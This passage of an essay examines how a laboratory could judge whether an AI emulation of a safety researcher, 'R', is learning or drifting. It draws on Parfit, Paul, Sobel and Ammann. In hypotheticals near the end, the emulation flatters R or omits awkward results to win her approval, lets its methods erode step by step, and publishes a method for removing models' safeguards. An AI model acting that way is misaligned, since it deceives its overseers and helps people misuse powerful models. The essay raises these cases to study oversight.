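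A fresh copy of the emulation, built from the same record but with no history, would provide the baseline:

gain = agreement between the working emulation and R's later decisions − agreement between the fresh copy and the same decisions.

A positive gain would mean the year's work had made the emulation more like the later R. If the gain were negative, the laboratory would have done better to restart the emulation from the record.

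Developers could use snapshot-then-probe to question the emulation without disturbing its run. They can't do this with R, and questioning her repeatedly might change her. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) found convincing evidence that taking part in the survey once affects people's later answers to at least some questions. It would be safer to use decisions R made in her normal work.

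Ten years of dated messages would suit this kind of test, but Guo and colleagues do not describe building a simulation from the earlier messages and comparing it with the later ones.

One obstacle is that the underlying model may have been trained on R's later work. A model trained in 2026 could reproduce her 2025 conclusions from memory. This would also raise the fresh copy's score, which could hide real learning by the working emulation. Telling the model to ignore that work may not be enough. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, people estimate the number of countries in Africa after seeing a number that tends to pull their guess towards it. Three of the models playing these people gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to more than 99% of cases.

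Developers could use a model whose training ended before the cut-off, but an older model would probably imitate R less well. They could compare the emulation with R's unpublished notebooks, although later papers by other people might still reveal which of her ideas had worked. The cleanest solution is to build the emulation now, let it work, and wait a year to see what R does. She would have to avoid reading its output until then, since it might influence her.

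R and her emulation would also have different experiences. By March, R might have lost a month to a broken experiment and changed her mind after talking to a student, while the emulation had read 300 papers and started another project. If they disagreed in December, it might be because they judged the same evidence differently or because they had seen different evidence. Developers could give the emulation the papers and results that R received, in the same order. That would test how it responds to her experiences, but not whether it would have looked for the same evidence itself. Ross and Bagnell found that imitators can fail in situations their own actions create, which is a reason to test both. To allow for the difference in evidence, developers would have to compare the emulation's conclusions with what R would have concluded from the emulation's experiences.

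The remaining obstacle is that R lives through 2025 only once. If she had a 10% chance of dropping a project and did drop it, nine in ten runs of a perfect emulation would not match her decision. Running many copies would help, because the share that drop the project is an estimate of how likely she was to drop it. If 10% of the copies built by one method drop it, and 40% of those built by another, R's decision is four-to-one evidence for the second method. But it is only one decision, so the first method could still be more accurate.

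Even 30 decisions would leave a lot of doubt. If the emulation matched R on 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 86%, and it would be wider if some decisions depended on others. Repeating the test with 50 researchers would narrow the interval to about two percentage points on either side if the decisions were independent. That would show how well the method works on average, but not whether it worked for R.

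## When a change counts as learning and when as lost fidelity

Comparing R's emulation with her later work can show that she and the emulation now disagree. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developers wanted the emulation to become.

They also have to ask whether the emulation is still R, whether its new conclusion is right, and whether the emulation is safe to rely on. The answers can differ. R might give up a true theory because a student mislabelled the data, and an emulation that made the same mistake would be faithful but wrong. An emulation that solved a problem R could never have solved would be right, but less like her. If R would have published a dangerous method, an emulation that published it would be faithful but unsafe.

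### Four standards

Under the *snapshot* standard, the emulation should stay as R was when her record closed. The best argument for this is that the laboratory chose R for what she had already done. Her record is fixed, so developers can compare the emulation with it without guessing how she would have changed. However, the strict version of the standard requires both R's opinions and her habits to stay the same, and these can conflict. If she always gave up hypotheses that failed a fair test, an emulation that holds on to one of hers after it fails has kept her opinion but lost her habit.

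The *counterfactual* standard requires the emulation to become what R would have become with the same experiences. A perfect imitation would meet it. The standard also suits a laboratory that wants a working scientist, because scientists learn.

The *process* standard allows any change that comes from reasons and methods R accepts. Developers can examine how a change came about without knowing where R would have ended up. The emulation may also discover things R would have missed, which is useful if it is meant to do work she has no time for.

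Under the *endorsement* standard, the emulation may change in ways that R approves on review. R knows things about her own standards that her record doesn't show. If she has always regretted dismissing students' ideas too quickly, for example, the snapshot standard would preserve that fault, but R could approve a change that removed it.

### Three changes in R's emulation

R has argued for years that a certain pattern in a model's activations predicts later deception. Her emulation repeats the main experiment on new models, finds no connection, and drops the hypothesis.

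The emulation also loses some of R's habit of doubt. It tries to refute its own argument on 80% of its pages in January, but on only 50% by July. Nobody can find a result, an argument or an instruction in the logs that explains the decline.

Finally, it begins to describe models' goals in a mathematical formalism that R never mentioned in her record, and soon it plans all its experiments using that formalism.

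| Change | Snapshot | Counterfactual | Process | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the hypothesis | Lost fidelity | Learning, if R would have dropped it | Learning, if the evidence was strong enough | Learning, if R agrees after seeing the data |
| Loses the habit of doubt | Lost fidelity | Lost fidelity, unless R would have lost it too | Lost fidelity | Probably lost fidelity |
| Adopts the formalism | Lost fidelity | No clear verdict | Learning, if it passes tests R accepts | Depends on whether R can understand it |

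Only the snapshot standard automatically condemns the emulation for dropping the hypothesis, but the others may disagree about how far it should have changed its mind. Suppose R gave the hypothesis a 90% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1. A replication like this one would fail 20% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 95% of the time if it were false. After one failure, the odds are

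9 × 0.20/0.95 ≈ 1.9,

or a probability of about 65%. A second independent failure would lower it to 29%. If R's methods require her to weigh evidence this way, one failure isn't enough for the emulation to conclude that the hypothesis is false. The process standard would therefore count its change of mind as an overreaction. R herself might have overreacted in the same way, in which case the counterfactual standard would accept it.

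The standards come closest to agreeing about the habit of doubt, with possible exceptions. If R's notebooks show that she stops attacking her own arguments about six months into every project, the decline would be acceptable under the counterfactual standard. R might also approve of it by mistake if she read only the finished papers, which could seem clearer with fewer objections.

None of these verdicts settles whether the change is right or safe. The replication may have failed because of a software bug that R would also have missed. If R was too cautious, the loss of doubt could make more of the emulation's conclusions correct while making its remaining errors harder to catch. The formalism may be an advance, but R's past conduct offers little evidence about what she would do with it.

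### What R would have become

The formalism illustrates a weakness in the counterfactual standard. Whether R would have adopted the formalism might depend on who explained it to her or whether the first problem she tried with it worked out, so a single copy's choice can't show whether that copy was faithful. Running many copies would help only if R had a definite probability of adopting the formalism, and there may be no such probability if her response depends on circumstances nobody has specified.

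A similar problem arises in philosophy for "ideal adviser" theories, which define a person's good as what a better-informed version of her would advise. An essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 compares these theories with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The essay points out that a definition of someone's good has to give an answer in every case, while a method for estimating what she values only has to be accurate enough to be useful. The counterfactual standard could likewise help developers even if it sometimes gave no answer.

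A participant in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of one attack on such theories, argues that an account of a person's good doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and some the other, the two lives may be incomparable. In that case, "no verdict" may be the correct entry for the formalism.

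If developers need a decision anyway, they could adapt the essay's suggestion of a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its members would be simulated versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. For R, developers might run 21 copies and follow the majority.

But a vote can make a common fault look like a settled judgement. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of reverting to the default persona, the chance that most of the 21 revert is about 83%. crazy88 raises the same worry about people. If most of the lives someone could lead would drive her insane, choosing the parliament at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Developers would have to check the copies against R's own pages before letting them vote.

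### When the work changes the standard used to judge it

The formalism could also change what the emulation counts as good research. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes her core preferences. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Vampires recommend it enthusiastically, but the person choosing can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like or what she would want as one.

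R's emulation is in a similar position to the vampires when it recommends the formalism. R thought a result was well explained when a simple experiment could reproduce it. After six months with the formalism, her emulation requires instead that the result follow from a few axioms. Its new papers are obscure by R's standard, and it now judges her old ones shallow. Paul's argument concerns what experiences are like for people, and an emulation may have none. Either way, the difficulty comes from the change in its preferences, which developers can observe in its choices.

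Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would prefer to be unmarried if she married and married if she stayed single. Her preferences can't provide a stable standard for the choice because the choice changes them. The formalism poses the reverse problem because R approves of her own position both before and after she learns it. She may reject the formalism until she learns it and approve of it afterwards, so the verdict depends on when she reviews it.

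One possible solution is to combine the judgements of earlier and later selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* attributes a sophisticated version of this to Richard Pettigrew, who weights each self's valuation and adds up the results. Suppose the earlier R rates the change at −4 and the R who has learned the formalism rates it at +6. With equal weights, the average is +1. If the earlier R gets 70% of the weight, it is −1. The result changes sign when her weight passes 60%, so developers need to know how much each version should count before they can use the method.

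Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. This is less of a problem for an emulation, which is already a separate system from R. She also doubts that the valuations of different selves can share a scale, and that objection still applies, because R's −4 and the emulation's +6 may not be in the same units.

Other philosophers think people can learn more in advance than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling provides some evidence about parenthood, and Amy Kind argues that a good enough imagination can work up from babysitting to what parenthood is like. R could similarly try the formalism on one small problem before judging a year of work with it. Paul replies to Harman that someone with close enough experience may already have gone through the transformation.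 By the time R knows the formalism well enough to judge it, her standards may have changed too.

### Promises made to an earlier self

R could try to prevent this by leaving instructions before the run begins. She might ask the laboratory to refuse if her emulation ever wants to stop using control experiments, however persuasive its reasons seem.

Parfit (1984) discusses a similar request in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian socialist will inherit estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give it away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe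 that she made her promise to the young man and that her husband can't release her from it.

He distinguishes this from a promise not to give someone cigarettes, even if the person begs for them. Addiction clouds the person's judgement, so his friend can refuse without thinking of him as somebody else. Similarly, if R's emulation asks to drop controls because its doubt has faded for no reason, the laboratory can treat its judgement as clouded. But if it presents a careful study showing that a particular control never changes the result, its judgement seems clear, and to refuse on R's behalf the laboratory would have to regard the emulation as no longer R.

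Parfit treats psychological connectedness, which includes links of memory and character, as a matter of degree, and he offers no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. He argues that a convict who is only weakly connected to the man who committed the crime deserves less punishment. Credit for past work might fade in the same way. R's 20 years of careful research are a reason to trust her emulation only if it still has the habits that made the research careful. An emulation that adopts the formalism may keep all of these habits, but one that stops doubting itself has lost one of the most important.

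In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that Parfit applies his principle to only one side. If one self can't commit another, the young Russian had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has probably changed over 20 years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. Her husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, traits and projects, so he may still have some right to release her from the promise.

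Beck's objections make it hard to treat R's instruction as a promise that binds her emulation. If the emulation is still R, it can change her instruction, and if it isn't, she may have no authority over it. R will also have changed by the time she reviews the work. But the laboratory can require any system to use controls, whether or not that system is still R, because controls catch errors.

### Advisers who know more than R

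A better-informed R might seem a better judge of her emulation. Peter Railton uses this idea to define a person's good as what she would want herself to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning (quoted in Rosati 1995). Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this kind of approach is unworkable.

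In crazy88's account, one of Sobel's objections is that a person has many informed selves because her outlook changes. A fully informed R in January might disagree with a fully informed R in December. Preferring one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice would again require a rule for weighing it.

Another objection is that the informed self may be unable to get the information she needs. Sobel holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can bias her view of the next. The informed self might therefore have to live one life, forget it, live another, and finally recover her memories of both. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike having lived it, so she might still judge it badly.

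Developers could run part of this thought experiment on an emulation. Suppose two new formalisms, F and G, could each replace R's methods. Ten copies spend a month with F and then a month with G, while ten others learn them in the opposite order. If eight copies in each group prefer whichever formalism they learned first, their preferences reflect the order more than R's judgement. Using fresh copies avoids the need for amnesia, but combining their experience is still difficult, because a copy that read another's notes about G would not become as fluent in it as the copy that wrote them.

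Rosati raises a different problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. According to Norlin's (1995) review, an adviser may need feelings a person lacks in order to understand that person's options. Someone without empathy, for example, might not care what her empathetic adviser wanted for her. An adviser able to appreciate very different lives might also have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality left with which to prefer one of them. In R's case, an adviser who could fully appreciate both R's old methods and the formalism might no longer have R's taste in research.

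Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about their options. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. The endorsement standard could use the same modest condition, with R reviewing the change when she was calm, had read the available evidence, and had enough time.

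Two later works also suggest that a limited form of the approach can survive. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* accepts that these theories face serious difficulties but finds some versions more plausible than their critics do. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. R's wish to be more patient with students would then be one of the motives she brought to the review, so she could approve of an emulation that had become more patient than she was.

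More information helps R most when she is judging whether a conclusion is right. *Against utilitarianism* quotes Enoch's argument that checking that a watch has fresh batteries matters because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct. Whether the activation pattern predicts deception doesn't depend on R's opinion, so better data should help her judge it better. Whether the emulation is still R may depend partly on what she cares about, so information that changed what she cared about might also change the answer.

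The limits that an ideal adviser lacks may also be part of who R is. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that such limits are fundamental to how people value things. R may distrust small experiments because each one takes her a month. If her emulation can repeat an experiment overnight, it may reasonably care less about getting everything right the first time. R might do the same with its resources, in which case the counterfactual standard would accept a change that the snapshot standard rejects.

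### When R can't follow the work

R's review also has a practical limit. If she can read difficult technical work carefully at 3,000 words an hour, she needs nearly seven hours to read the 20,000 words her emulation writes each day. With one hour a day, she can read 15% of them. If the formalism takes 200 hours to learn, she needs 200 working days at an hour a day, and the emulation keeps writing in the meantime.

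Summaries would save time, but R would then be approving the emulation's description of its work rather than the work itself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self can reasonably want a person to want is limited by what it can reliably convey to her. By this reasoning, R's emulation can ask for her informed approval only as far as it can explain its reasons in a form she can check. If she would need years to follow the explanation, the emulation is asking for her trust instead.

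R could still judge the formalism by its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but can't describe it. Someone who knows this can rationally decide to look without knowing what the experience will be like. R could test the formalism on 50 experiments whose outcomes nobody knows yet. If the emulation predicts 40 correctly with the formalism and a fresh copy predicts 30 correctly without it, she has some evidence that the formalism works.

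That test mainly checks whether the formalism is right. It gives R little information about whether the emulation still judges evidence as she would. It also can't establish safety outside the conditions she tested, since a method that predicts the behaviour of small models may fail on larger ones.

Another risk is that the emulation will influence the reviewer. It has studied R's writing closely and may know which arguments she finds hard to resist. If it wins her approval for a change by flattering her or leaving out an awkward result, her approval is weak evidence that the change was acceptable. The laboratory therefore also has to apply the process standard and examine how R came to approve the change.

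### How a change came about

Nora Ammann's central claim in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones. On her procedural account, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happened, which is a separate question from whether the new values are good.

She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, but Daniel directed the change and could have stopped at any time. Finley's case is less clear. Finley has no interest in jazz at first, but becomes obsessed with it after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. The company's financial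 incentives partly shaped those recommendations.

As a starting point, Ammann proposes that self-determination, including the ability to slow, stop or redirect the process, is an important part of legitimacy. Her account is about people influenced by AI systems, so applying it to an AI that imitates a person extends it.

The emulation that runs a replication and weighs the result is most like Daniel. It looked for evidence, and it can repeat the experiment if it doubts the outcome. The fading habit of doubt is closer to Finley's case. If the people who selected the emulation's training pages preferred confident writing, their preference may have made it more confident without giving it any reason to be. The formalism could fit either pattern, since the emulation might have chosen it after comparing it with alternatives or absorbed it from a month of papers that all used it.

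Self-determination can't be the whole test for an emulation, because developers control its weights and context window. The developers would have to provide the means of correction, such as keeping an earlier version, recording why each change happened, and letting R or the emulation ask for a pause. R's own methods would also have to govern the process, since an emulation that no longer resembled her could still direct its own changes effectively.

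Under the process standard, R's methods can still disappear in small steps. Suppose R requires 1,000 test cases in an important experiment. Each month the emulation lowers the requirement by 10%, for a reason R would accept on its own. After a year it requires only 282. Developers therefore need to compare the emulation's current methods with the ones R accepted at the start. But if they forbid any change to those methods, the emulation can't learn better ones.

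Ammann accepts that a rule based on legitimacy would sometimes reject changes that were good by other measures, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. A faulty update might similarly give an emulation a better sense of which experiments to run. Under the process standard, that would be lost fidelity even if every later prediction proved right. A laboratory could reasonably keep the useful predictions and stop treating the emulation as R.

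### Why a faithful change can still be unsafe

Even a change that met all three standards that allow learning could be dangerous, because R herself may judge badly in conditions she has never faced. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, points out that machine learning systems tend to fail when conditions differ from their training conditions, and sees no reason to expect human values to avoid this problem. *Human safety problem*, a collection of remarks on the subject, quotes a description of humans as "safe" only in that they have passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

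R's good judgement developed in a laboratory where experiments took weeks and colleagues could refuse to help. Her emulation may run thousands of experiments overnight and work with copies that share its opinions. *Human safety problem* also suggests that human friendliness is largely instrumental and serves cooperation with people of similar power. If that is even partly true of R, an emulation with far more power than its colleagues might become less considerate, just as R herself would with the same power.

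Suppose the emulation finds a quick method for removing a model's safeguards. R has always published her methods in full and would have published this one, so the emulation would be faithful to her if it did the same. Everything in the paper might be correct, and R might even approve it on review, but it would still help people misuse powerful models. Cohen and Hutter argue that a good imitator would not deliberately wipe out humanity, but their argument does not rule out this kind of mistake.

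Scale can add to the risk even if the emulation is exactly as careful as R. Suppose each decision that could cause serious harm has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so. Over a career with 50 such decisions, R has about a 5% chance of causing serious harm at least once. If many copies of the emulation make 5,000 such decisions, the chance is more than 99%.

Developers could reduce the danger by keeping the emulation's working conditions close to those in which R has shown good judgement. They might introduce new powers slowly, give it colleagues who disagree with it, and require outside approval for irreversible actions. R's unease about a conclusion could also be a check on a clever argument for it, but that unease developed in familiar conditions too and may be no more reliable than the argument. These precautions would slow the work and might change what the emulation learned from it.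 The laboratory might still need them even if R had read the plan, agreed with every step, and said she would have done the same.
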